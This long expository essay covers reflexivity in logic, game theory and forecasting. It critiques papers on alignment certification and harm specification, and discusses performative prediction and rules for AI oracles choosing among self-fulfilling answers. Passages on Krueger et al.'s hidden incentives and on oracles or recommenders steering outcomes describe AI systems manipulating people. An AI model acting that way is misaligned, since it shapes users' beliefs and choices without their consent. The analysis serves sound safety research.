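- Bob the optimist gives probability 0.9 to "rich", and Bob the pessimist gives it 0.3. Both know Ann's type.

These two lines determine the whole infinite hierarchy. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob is 90 per cent confident in the field. She is certain that he knows she thinks this, and so on.

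The types are circular, since we describe Ann's through Bob's and Bob's through Ann's. Even so, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that, under mild mathematical conditions, there is a universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree. For example, Ann's joint beliefs about the field and Bob's beliefs must imply the same odds for the field as her beliefs about the field alone. Mertens and Zamir built the space level by level, much as Kripke built the extension of "true", and took the limit. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, point out that such constructions have to restrict which sets of states a player can have beliefs about. Otherwise the space would contain as many types as there are sets of types, which is impossible because, as Georg Cantor proved, a set always has more subsets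 than members.

With a different notion of belief, the circle does lead to an impossibility theorem. In 2006 Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, asked whether the following could be the case:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

An assumption here is a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. If all Bob knows about today is that it is Monday or Tuesday, then that is his assumption. He also believes that it is a weekday, but he doesn't assume it.

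In their model, each player has a set of possible states, and in each state considers some of the other player's states possible. A player believes a statement if it holds in all the states the player considers possible, and assumes it if those are exactly the states in which it holds. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. That is, a state x is in D if, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob does not consider x possible. Now suppose that Ann, in state x, believes that Bob assumes D.

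1. Every Bob she considers possible then considers exactly the states in D possible.
2. If x is in D, all these Bobs consider x possible. But by the definition of D none of them does, and Ann considers at least one Bob possible, so this is a contradiction.
3. If x is not in D, at least one of these Bobs considers x possible. But he considers only states in D possible, so this is a contradiction too.

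So Ann can't have this belief. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, for every statement about one player that is true in some state, the other player has a state in which he assumes it. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which is the standard logical language with "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some". This result matters to game theorists because, as Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) note, modern treatments often assume a type structure that contains all possible beliefs.

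The theorem sets a limit in principle, but only for a particular class of languages. Brandenburger and Keisler also construct complete models for a language that has "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but no "not". Based on other models that do exist, they think the impossibility also requires the strongest-belief condition. Belief and assumption are still well defined, each in a single line. The theorem shows only that no model of Ann and Bob can contain every assumption they might make about each other.

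A reflexive statement can have a clear meaning even if a particular person can't know it. "It is raining, but Ann doesn't know it" may well be true, and Bob may know it. Ann can't, because she would have to know that it is raining, which would make the statement false. If Bob tells her, it becomes false for the same reason. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, draws on earlier work by Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard to generalise this to a single ideal reasoner, who is never wrong and always knows what she does and doesn't know. The statements she can't know are exactly those that become false if someone announces them often enough.

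### Values that survive a reversal

The liar paradox, Cantor's theorem and Ann's impossible belief share a pattern, which a square table with yes or no in every cell can illustrate. Reversing each answer on the diagonal gives a new list that differs from the first row in the first place, the second row in the second place, and so on. The new list therefore isn't a row of the table, so no such table can have every possible list of answers among its rows.

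The argument has two requirements, which Abramsky and Zvesper state in general form, following the mathematician F. William Lawvere. The table must be able to represent every list of the relevant kind, and there must be an operation, such as reversal, that changes every value. If the operation leaves some value unchanged (a fixed point), there need be no contradiction. Reversal leaves Kripke's "no value" unchanged, because the negation of a sentence without a value also has no value. Operations that only add to what is true also have fixed points under general conditions, which helps to explain why Brandenburger and Keisler could find complete models once they excluded "not".

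Probabilities offer another way to avoid contradiction, because reversal turns a probability p into 1 − p, which leaves one half unchanged. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this to let programs reason about each other. Suppose two programs that have each other's source code play matching pennies, in which the first wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the second wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. If each could predict the other perfectly, there would be no consistent outcome, since whichever program was going to lose would switch.

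In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than p. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

A liar program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite, returning 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never return 1. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be one half,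 which means the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once. They also show that players who use such an oracle to maximise their expected payoff reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only her own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

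No ordinary program can do an oracle's job exactly. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually become right, though it can never detect that they have. The paper also acknowledges that the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. Reflective oracles therefore show that mutual prediction is consistent, but give no practical way to do it.

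### Two recent claims of impossibility

Two recent papers argue that nobody can fully certify that an AI system is aligned, or fully specify what counts as harm. If their arguments were sound and also applied to manipulation, sceptics would have a proof that manipulation cannot be fully defined.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, takes a definition of alignment as given and asks whether anyone can check that a system meets it. A perfect checking procedure would never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and run in a reasonable time (growing no faster than a fixed power of the system's size). Agarwal claims that no procedure can do all three, and gives two reasons.

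The first is computational. For some kinds of neural network, checking that every input gives an acceptable output is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every such system, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all of them have it or none do. This part of the argument is sound, but Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models, with their limited context and precision, are not systems of this kind. Agarwal's claim about ordinary networks is too broad, since it covers "any non-trivial alignment property". The property "returns at least 0.5 on this particular input" is non-trivial, but one can check it by running the network once.

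The second reason is that a checker can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system with a threshold θ between 0 and 1, which returns 1 for every input above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a checker that tries none of these inputs can't tell them apart. But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, and a checker that can read θ can decide whether the system is aligned. The proof therefore works only for checkers that see only outputs.

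Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network that should return at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A cautious checking method certified up to 49 per cent of the region. However, the network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so it may really have failed somewhere in the region, in which case certifying the whole region would have been wrong.

This argument doesn't involve reflexivity, because the definition of alignment stays fixed while someone checks a system against it. It would be the same for systems that only sorted parcels. Applied to manipulation, it would show at most that we can't always verify that a system never manipulates anyone, and that claim already assumes we know what manipulation is.

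Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses two quantities from information theory to challenge the idea that harm can be fully specified. The entropy of harm, H(O), measures our uncertainty about whether a case is harmful before we see any specification. The mutual information, I(O;I), measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is always smaller than H(O) if the true standard of harm is external to the specification.

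The proof is a two-step sketch. The external standard contains information that the specification lacks, and a perfect specification would lack none, so no specification is perfect. But a standard can lie outside a specification and still match it. Suppose a town's residents regard noise as harmful exactly when it exceeds 60 decibels, and a programmer who has listened to them writes the same rule into a program. If half of all noises exceed the limit, H(O) is 1 bit, and the rule removes all of that uncertainty. The residents' standard is still external to the program in the ordinary sense. If "external" instead means that the specification must miss something, the proof assumes its conclusion. Without that assumption, one can prove only that I(O;I) is at most H(O).

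Young also argues that words like "harm" are ambiguous, because people may mean physical injury, distress or financial loss, and conjectures from this that no formal system can guarantee alignment. In support, Young infers that I(O;I) is smaller than H(O) because H(O) is greater than zero, but the noise rule shows that this doesn't follow. Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about harm, but H(O) would still be 1 bit if everyone agreed which half of the cases were harmful.

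Circularity appears in Young's paper only in an informal remark that one can't describe the possible states of the world without already knowing what harm is. Even if that is true, Kripke's method and the revision theory can give definite answers for many circular definitions. Young's more persuasive examples concern values, and the difficulty they raise for a specification doesn't come from reflexivity. In medical triage, for example, a doctor may have to choose between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries, and "minimise harm" doesn't determine how she should weigh them.

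### What a proof about manipulation would need

Suppose somebody publishes a program that takes a full description of a salesman and his customer and predicts whether their coming conversation will be manipulative. Sam, a salesman, runs the program on himself and his customer before they meet. If it returns "manipulative", he explains the product honestly. If it returns "not manipulative", he lies about the product. The program is wrong about Sam either way. This diagonal argument shows that no program that always returns one of these two answers can be right about every salesman who is able to run it.

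This is a real impossibility, but it concerns prediction. Anyone who listens to the conversation can tell whether Sam lied and apply the definition. A proof that manipulation is undefinable would have to show that even a judge who sees everything that happens could not always judge correctly. For that to happen, the verdict would have to change the fact being judged.

That could happen if the standard were a person's own reaction to the verdict. Suppose an influence counts as manipulative if and only if Nora rejects it after hearing the official verdict on it. If officials tell her that she was manipulated, she resents being treated as a fool and embraces the influence. If they tell her that she wasn't, she becomes suspicious and rejects it. Whichever verdict they give is therefore wrong.

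But this defeats only one definition. Another could use what Nora thinks before she hears the verdict, and a general proof would have to find a case like hers for every definition in the class it covers. This is the requirement that the table represent every list, and none of the theorems above shows that manipulation meets it. The proof would also have to rule out verdicts that remain correct after people react to them. If officials could report a degree of manipulation, and Nora's resistance rose or fell smoothly with the number, some number could still be correct after she heard it, as the banker's forecast of 40 per cent was.

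Finally, the proof would need a case that people can judge clearly after careful thought. If thoughtful people can't say whether contrary Nora was manipulated, then a definition that leaves her case unsettled matches their judgement, and it may still be right about the phone game.

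## Can a forecast be correct if announcing it changes the outcome?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible in principle. Other economists, and later computer scientists, worked out which forecasts this is true of, and under which standard of correctness. Nobody has done the same for manipulation, but the forecasting dispute suggests what such an answer might look like.

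### Morgenstern's endless chain

Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, sorts Morgenstern's arguments against economic forecasting by subject. He argued that economic data come in samples too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the processes behind prices follow only loose laws. He also argued that once an economist publishes a forecast, consumers anticipate what it predicts, and their reactions make it false. Only the argument about consumers concerns reflexivity, because the other two would hold even if economists never published their forecasts.

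According to Friedman in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared forecasting with the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes takes a train towards Dover with Moriarty in pursuit, and Holmes could get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Canterbury is safer. But Moriarty can work this out and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was much worse in a real economy because it involves more people.

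The philosopher Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", and thought it destroyed the objectivity of what social scientists say about society. In the myth, an oracle foretold that Oedipus would kill his father and marry his mother, and he did both because he tried to escape the prophecy. People's reactions can therefore make a forecast come true, so Morgenstern needed the further claim that they always push the outcome away from whatever the forecaster announces.

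### The fixed-point reply

Suppose the share of a town's electors who vote depends on the published forecast p according to the reaction function g(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. Turnout falls as the forecast rises because more people decide that their votes aren't needed. If a forecaster publishes 0.6, turnout is 0.46. Publishing 0.46 instead would have led to a turnout of 0.516, and publishing 0.516 would have led to 0.4936. This is Morgenstern's endless chain, but here it converges to 0.5, which is a correct forecast when published because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

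Morgenstern was right that such a chain of corrections may never end, but a correct forecast can exist even if the chain doesn't converge. If the reaction function were g(p) = 1 − p, her corrections would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 for ever, yet a forecast of 0.5 would still come true.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls both made this point in general. Both used a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In its usual form, the theorem applies to any set of points in finitely many dimensions that is closed, bounded and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Every continuous function from such a set to itself has at least one fixed point. A function is continuous if it has no jumps, so a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

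The proof is short when the forecast is a single share between 0 and 1:

1. If the forecaster announces 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so g(0) − 0 is zero or more.
2. If she announces 1, the outcome can't be higher than the forecast, so g(1) − 1 is zero or less.
3. If g has no jumps, the difference g(p) − p can't get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere.
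4. At that point the outcome equals the forecast.

Forecasting the shares of several parties at once requires Brouwer's full theorem, which implies that a correct forecast is available in every election with a continuous reaction function. Pollsters' successful forecasts don't establish this, because a pollster can be right by luck.

Grunberg and Modigliani applied the argument to the market for an ordinary commodity. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the price in their model depends on suppliers' expectations, which depend on the published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty is private prediction, which means working out what will happen when nobody announces a forecast. If an economist can do that, publishing the forecast adds no obstacle in principle.

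The forecaster might avoid the loop by publishing what would have happened if she had said nothing. Some researchers have proposed asking AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, this kind of question. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise is false. Townspeople who learn that 60 per cent would have voted without a forecast still don't know how many will vote now.

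### What the forecaster has to know

Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast may exist without anybody being able to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, meaning how the outcome depends on the forecast, including how far people believe her. Suppose potato growers plant more when they expect a high price, so that a sack sells for £30 minus half the price they expect. If they fully believe the forecast, £20 is correct. If they only half believe it, they expect the average of the forecast and last year's price of £26. A forecast of £20 then leads them to expect £23, and the price turns out to be £18.50. The correct forecast in this case is £18.80.

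Mistakes of this kind can also persist. Palacio-Vera reports that Rothschild extended the analysis in 1964 to a "cobweb" market, in which growers decide how much to plant before they know the price. The price settled after ever smaller swings when the public forecast was perfect, but never reached equilibrium when the forecast was imperfect.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people choose between two options and revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If enough of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes her, she can make a correct public forecast even where a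 correct private one is impossible. Her main obstacle is then credibility, because depositors will bring about whichever outcome she convinces them to expect.

These are practical barriers, but Brouwer's conditions can also fail. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

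### A contrarian town

In the simplest case where no forecast can be correct, the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a radio station announces a forecast p each morning of the share of a town's commuters who will drive over the bridge. The commuters all hate queues, so they drive if p is below 0.5 and take the train otherwise. The share who actually drive is therefore 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 could come true, but everyone drives if the station forecasts 0, and nobody does if it forecasts 1. The station therefore cannot announce a correct forecast, even in principle.

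Some critics think this problem undermines the 1954 argument altogether. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". An elector either votes or stays at home, so a town of 1,000 electors has only 1,001 possible turnouts, and a function on a finite set of values may have no fixed point.

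Barrow is right about the theorem, but discrete choices cause much smaller forecast errors if people differ. Suppose some commuters put up with a crowded bridge and others avoid even light traffic, so that the forecasts at which they switch to the train are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person still makes a yes-or-no choice, but when the forecast is p, the share who drive is very nearly 1 − p. With 1,000 such commuters, the share moves in steps of 0.001, and some forecast is correct to within 0.001. The forecaster fails in the contrarian town because everyone there switches at the same point. We have to observe real commuters to find out how much their switching points differ.

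The argument continued for decades. Henshel published a "social psychological critique" of the possibility theorem in 1995, and Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

### Forecasting at random

If Holmes and Moriarty both choose their stations at random with suitable probabilities, neither gains by thinking one step further, as with the programs that played matching pennies. A forecaster can use the same solution. Morgenstern later wrote *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with the mathematician John von Neumann. The book uses the Holmes example again, and according to Friedman, Morgenstern saw it as a natural outgrowth of his work on forecasting.

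*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applies randomisation to public forecasts. It belongs to performative prediction, the branch of learning theory that studies predictions that change the data they predict. The paper covers cases in which a forecast changes the outcome but not the facts it was based on. For example, a doctor may use a patient's age and smoking history to predict heart disease. Her prediction may change his treatment and habits, and so his chance of falling ill, but it can't change his past smoking.

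Write x for the facts about a person, p for the forecast and y for what happens, with p and y between 0 and 1. The doctor may choose p partly at random. Perdomo calls her forecasts performatively multicalibrated, with error at most ε, for a collection of tests if every test c in the collection satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

where E is the average over people, forecasts and the outcomes that these forecasts bring about. A test gives each case a weight and checks whether the weighted errors cancel out. Suppose half of the patients smoke and the doctor forecasts 0.3 for everyone, but 40 per cent of the smokers and 20 per cent of the others fall ill. With the constant test, c = 1, the average error is zero. With a test that counts only smokers, it is 0.05, so she has underestimated their risk.

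According to Perdomo, the 1954 papers required forecasts to pass only the constant test. If the collection contained every bounded test, each forecast would have to match the real chance of the outcome, given the facts and the forecast itself. For yes-or-no outcomes, an equivalent definition is that someone limited to a corresponding set of tests could not tell the real outcomes from fake ones drawn at random according to the forecasts.

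The method for finding such forecasts has three steps:

1. Take an online calibration method, which is a strategy for a repeated game against an opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule that turns facts into a forecast. The opponent sees the rule, then picks a case and an outcome. The method guarantees that after T rounds the weighted errors add up to at most Regret(T) on every test, where Regret(T) grows more slowly than T.
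2. Play n rounds with the public in place of the opponent. The public may react strangely, but the method already copes with an opponent who is trying to defeat it.
3. Keep the n rules. For each new person, pick one of them at random and announce its forecast.

Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

where |C| is the number of tests. Several known methods have a regret that grows like √n, so the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n, and it takes four times as many cases to halve it. No method can improve on this rate without further assumptions, because estimating the bias of an ordinary coin is already this slow. The bound is loose for small samples. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, one of these methods guarantees an error of at most about 0.21 after 10,000 cases, and 0.021 after a million.

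The theorem doesn't require the public's reaction to be continuous. Most earlier results assumed that a small change in the forecast has only a small effect. That assumption excludes common situations, such as a school where counsellors give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

### Which tests can the bridge forecast pass?

Suppose the radio station announces either 0.49 or 0.51 each morning, chosen at random with equal probability. If it announces 0.49, everyone drives, and the error y − p is 0.51. If it announces 0.51, nobody drives, and the error is −0.51.

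| Test | Weight at 0.49 | Weight at 0.51 | Average weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The forecast itself | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.0051 |
| Only forecasts below 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Plus below 0.5, minus otherwise | 1 | −1 | 0.51 |

The station passes the constant test exactly and comes close to passing any test whose weight changes slowly with the forecast. By announcing 0.499 and 0.501 instead, it could cut the error on the second test to about −0.0005. But it fails any test whose weight differs sharply between the two announcements, and a commuter could apply such a test if she noticed that "49 per cent" always comes before a jam.

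No other way of randomising would help, as the last test in the table shows. If the forecast p is below 0.5, everyone drives and the weighted error is 1 − p, which is more than a half. If p is 0.5 or more, nobody drives and the error is −p, which the weight of −1 turns into p, at least a half. So the average weighted error is at least a half, whatever the station does.

This doesn't contradict Perdomo's theorem, which assumes that an online method exists for the chosen tests. K29, the method Perdomo uses as an example, works for tests that are continuous in the forecast, but on the bridge no method could work for the last test in the table. Perdomo's summary that one can "always" predict social events accurately is therefore true only for a suitable set of tests. Morgenstern's claim is true of the contrarian town if a correct forecast must hold each time the station makes it, but false if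 a forecast counts as correct when its errors on continuous tests are small.

Absurd forecasts can pass a weak set of tests. If K29 only has to pass the constant test, it adds up the past errors, then announces 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. In the bridge example, it first announces 1, and nobody drives. The total is now −1, so it announces 0, and everybody drives. This brings the total back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average forecast and the average outcome are both one half, so the station passes, although every announcement was as wrong as it could be.

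Adding the forecast itself as a second test rules this out. On the bridge, the outcome is always on the opposite side of one half from the forecast, so the errors can cancel on both tests only if the station keeps nearly all its forecasts close to one half, which amounts to saying that it doesn't know what will happen.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

On the bridge, a forecast near one half is poor, but its average squared error of about 0.26 is close to the smallest possible there. Perdomo also gives an example in which the forecaster could do far better. Suppose a school tells its pupils their chance of passing an exam, and the announcement changes that chance. If the school announces a chance p of 0.5 or less, the real chance becomes p + 0.01, and if it announces more than 0.5, the real chance becomes p − 0.01. Again, no single forecast matches the real chance. But the school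 can announce 0.5 to a random half of the pupils and 0.501 to the rest. The average forecast then equals the pass rate exactly, and no continuous test will find much wrong if the two numbers are close enough.

These forecasts explain none of the variation between pupils, since the school tells every pupil almost the same number and about half of them pass. The average squared error is about 0.25. If the school instead told every pupil that he was certain to pass, 99 per cent would pass, and the error would be 0.01.

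In performative prediction, a forecast can look right and still be poor. Performative risk is a forecast's average error on the outcomes it brings about.

- A forecast is *performatively stable* if no alternative in a given class would have a smaller error on the outcomes that this forecast brought about.
- A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no alternative in the class has a smaller performative risk, with each alternative judged on the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

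The school's forecasts near one half are stable. When half of the pupils pass, "everyone will pass" has an error of 0.5 on the existing records, so a statistician who had only those records would advise against it. She would miss the fact that the records would have been different if the school had announced it. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, anyone who passes a suitable set of calibration tests is also stable. But in the school's case the stable forecasts have practically the highest performative risk of all. (Perdomo puts the maximum at exactly one half, but a forecast of 0.49 is worse by 0.0001, which makes no difference to the argument.)

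A forecast can therefore be consistent with its own effects without being adequate. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But performative optimality doesn't guarantee adequacy either. If the school told every pupil that they were certain to fail, 1 per cent would pass, and the error would again be 0.01. Squared error therefore rates ruining every pupil's chances the same as securing them. To prefer one, the school needs a standard that counts passing as better than failing, and Perdomo notes that the measure of loss can include this preference.

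A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy also has an incentive to make people predictable, as Carroll and colleagues' recommender did. Heitzig has the same worry about AI oracles. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, a system that picks one is also choosing what happens, although its designers built it only to answer questions.

### From forecasts to verdicts

How much of this applies to manipulation depends on what the forecast measures. Suppose a video site publishes a forecast of the share of its users who will say next month that the site manipulated them. Publishing it may change the share, because some users had never thought about the question before. If a user's answer depends only on fixed facts about her and on the forecast she sees, Perdomo's method applies, and the site can learn to make calibrated forecasts. But the site could also get its users to stop minding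 manipulation, and then correctly forecast that 2 per cent will complain. That forecast would not show how many users the site had manipulated.

This gap doesn't arise for turnout, because a clerk can count the votes. Before we can call a verdict about manipulation correct, we need a fact for it to match. Brouwer's theorem can't establish that fact, because a bad definition of manipulation can yield a degree that stays correct after the announcement as easily as a good one can.

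Randomising is also less useful for verdicts than for forecasts. An official could toss a coin to decide whether to tell contrary Nora that she was manipulated. Over many cases, the share of "manipulated" verdicts would match the share of people who rejected the influence, just as the radio station's average forecast matches the average traffic, but every verdict would be wrong. An insurer who only needs the total might not care, but Nora wants to know about her own case.

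Perdomo's assumption that a forecast leaves the starting facts unchanged is also hard to meet. A forecast doesn't alter a patient's smoking history, but a recommender's choices today help form the tastes that will be its starting facts tomorrow. The online part of the method still works here because it assumes nothing about how the opponent picks the next case, but the final step doesn't, because it applies old rules to new people and assumes they react as earlier people did. Even the online guarantee covers only the gap between forecasts and recorded outcomes, so it can't show which of a user's ratings should count once the recommender has changed her tastes.

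## If several equilibria exist, can one be singled out and computed?

Several different forecasts may each match their own effects. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and her effort and their money both depend on it. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes the number announced. Each of these answers would be accurate, but which one the oracle gives determines whether the startup will probably fail or probably succeed.

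The answer 0.8 is an unstable threshold between two stable answers, 0.1 and 0.9. By Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction, announcing 0.82 makes the real chance about 0.823, and a forecaster who kept correcting her forecast to match would climb to 0.9. Announcing 0.78 makes the real chance about 0.776, and her corrections would take her down to 0.1.

### Why accuracy can't make the choice

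Suppose the oracle's designers score it by squared error, the rule that gave the school the same score whether it ruined its pupils' chances or secured them. If forecasting p makes p the true probability, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. If training had left the oracle tending to favour 0.1 over 0.9, or the reverse, the designers could not tell from its record of accuracy.

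Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already studied learners that can gain by changing the data they will see. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, "revealed" if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if it actually behaves that way. For an oracle scored on squared error, an incentive to prefer 0.9 to 0.8 is present, but it may not be revealed if the training method ignores the later effects of each answer. Watching the oracle may not show whether the incentive is revealed, since a weak learner can fail to pursue an incentive that a stronger one would. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

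Heitzig worries about what a capable oracle could learn to do, and he has no evidence that any existing oracle does it. He tries to remove the oracle's choice but not the answer's influence on the founder, because people consult oracles in order to act on what they hear.

### Reporting a set of answers

His remedy is to let the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It has these steps:

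1. For every set C that the oracle might announce, estimate f(C), the chance of success once people have heard C. The empty set stands for declining to answer, and f(∅) is the baseline, which is 0.4 in the example.
2. Require the set to be correct after its announcement. The obvious condition is that f(C) lies in C, but this is too weak. The set that contains only 0.1 meets it, and so does the set that contains only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. "Anything from 0 to 1" meets it too.
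3. Allow for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that can result when a reader adopts some part of it and acts on that part. In symbols, C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.
4. Write F(C) for the right-hand side of this equation. If C grows, readers have more parts to choose from, so F(C) can grow but never shrink. The Knaster–Tarski theorem says that an operation of this kind on sets always has a fixed point, and that one fixed point lies inside all the others.
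5. Report this least fixed point.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one allows the founder's reaction to have jumps, and it picks out a particular fixed point as well as proving that one exists. As with Kripke's least fixed point, one can build the answer up from nothing. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is 0.4, so 0.4 belongs to the set. A reader who adopts 0.4 brings about 0.31, so that belongs too. A reader who adopts 0.31 brings about 0.23, and one who keeps both values in mind brings about 0.27. Each round adds values and removes none. Heitzig also includes any value that the list approaches without reaching, such as 0.10. The final answer runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points from there up to 0.40.

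If people don't react to forecasts, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. A set also exists when no single forecast can be correct. In the contrarian town, suppose that 60 per cent of commuters drive when the station makes no forecast, and that they react to the midpoint of any set it announces. The least answer is then "0, 0.6 or 1", which is correct but barely helps a commuter decide whether to drive.

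### Who chooses the rule?

The least answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both forecasts would come true. The process starts from the baseline of 0.4, below the threshold, so it finds only the pessimistic equilibrium. Heitzig's second rule gives the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-number forecast that would come true. In the example, this even-handed answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

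Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. The choice greatly affects the founder's chance of success, which is about 0.22 if she hears the least answer and about 0.41 if she hears the even-handed one. In his formula, she reacts to the middle of the announced range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chances towards 0.4. The oracle chooses nothing under either rule, so the difference comes from whoever picked the rule.

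The designers also have to decide what kind of set to allow. Isolated points are awkward to report, so they might require an interval, which here would run from 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves that, under three conditions, the least interval runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and correcting herself. The conditions are that a higher announcement never lowers the outcome, the reaction has no jumps, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it.

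A small error in estimating the baseline can therefore move the answer from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose the founder reacts only to the middle of the range and ambiguity doesn't trouble her. The interval is 0.10 to 0.79 with a baseline of 0.79, but 0.81 to 0.90 with a baseline of 0.81. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to every set it might announce, although it observes their reaction only to the one it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. It matters for safety as well as accuracy, because an oracle that can't choose its answer could still affect the outcome through biased estimates.

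Verdicts face the same difficulty in Nora's case, where either the recruiter or the counsellor could consistently count as the manipulator. Listing both possibilities would be honest, but Nora still would not know which person to avoid.

### Asking a different question

A counterfactual oracle reports what would happen if nobody heard its answer, so it does not need a rule for choosing among equilibria. It would give the founder 0.4, but her chance falls to 0.31 once she reads that answer. Heitzig's sets always contain the baseline, along with other values that may result from reading the answer.

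*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, a layer of program code around it, selects which predictions to release. The Predictor treats an announcement as an action that somebody might take, and it estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. For example, announcing a probability of 0.1 might lead to a true probability of 0.1, announcing 0.4 to 0.31, and announcing 0.9 to 0.9. Two of these announcements would be accurate, but the question of what would follow each one still has a single answer, so the Predictor itself doesn't need a fixed point.

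The Scaffold then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using criteria that people wrote down in advance and can audit. One suggested criterion is to prefer the safer candidate. This might favour announcing 0.1 if the startup made something dangerous, but it may not settle the choice for an ordinary bakery. If no forecast would come true, the Scaffold can pick one with the smallest mismatch. On the contrarian bridge, that forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every day. Heitzig proposes his own rule as a criterion that would leave the Scaffold no discretion, but he notes that his rule gives a set, while the Scaffold is designed to release one output.

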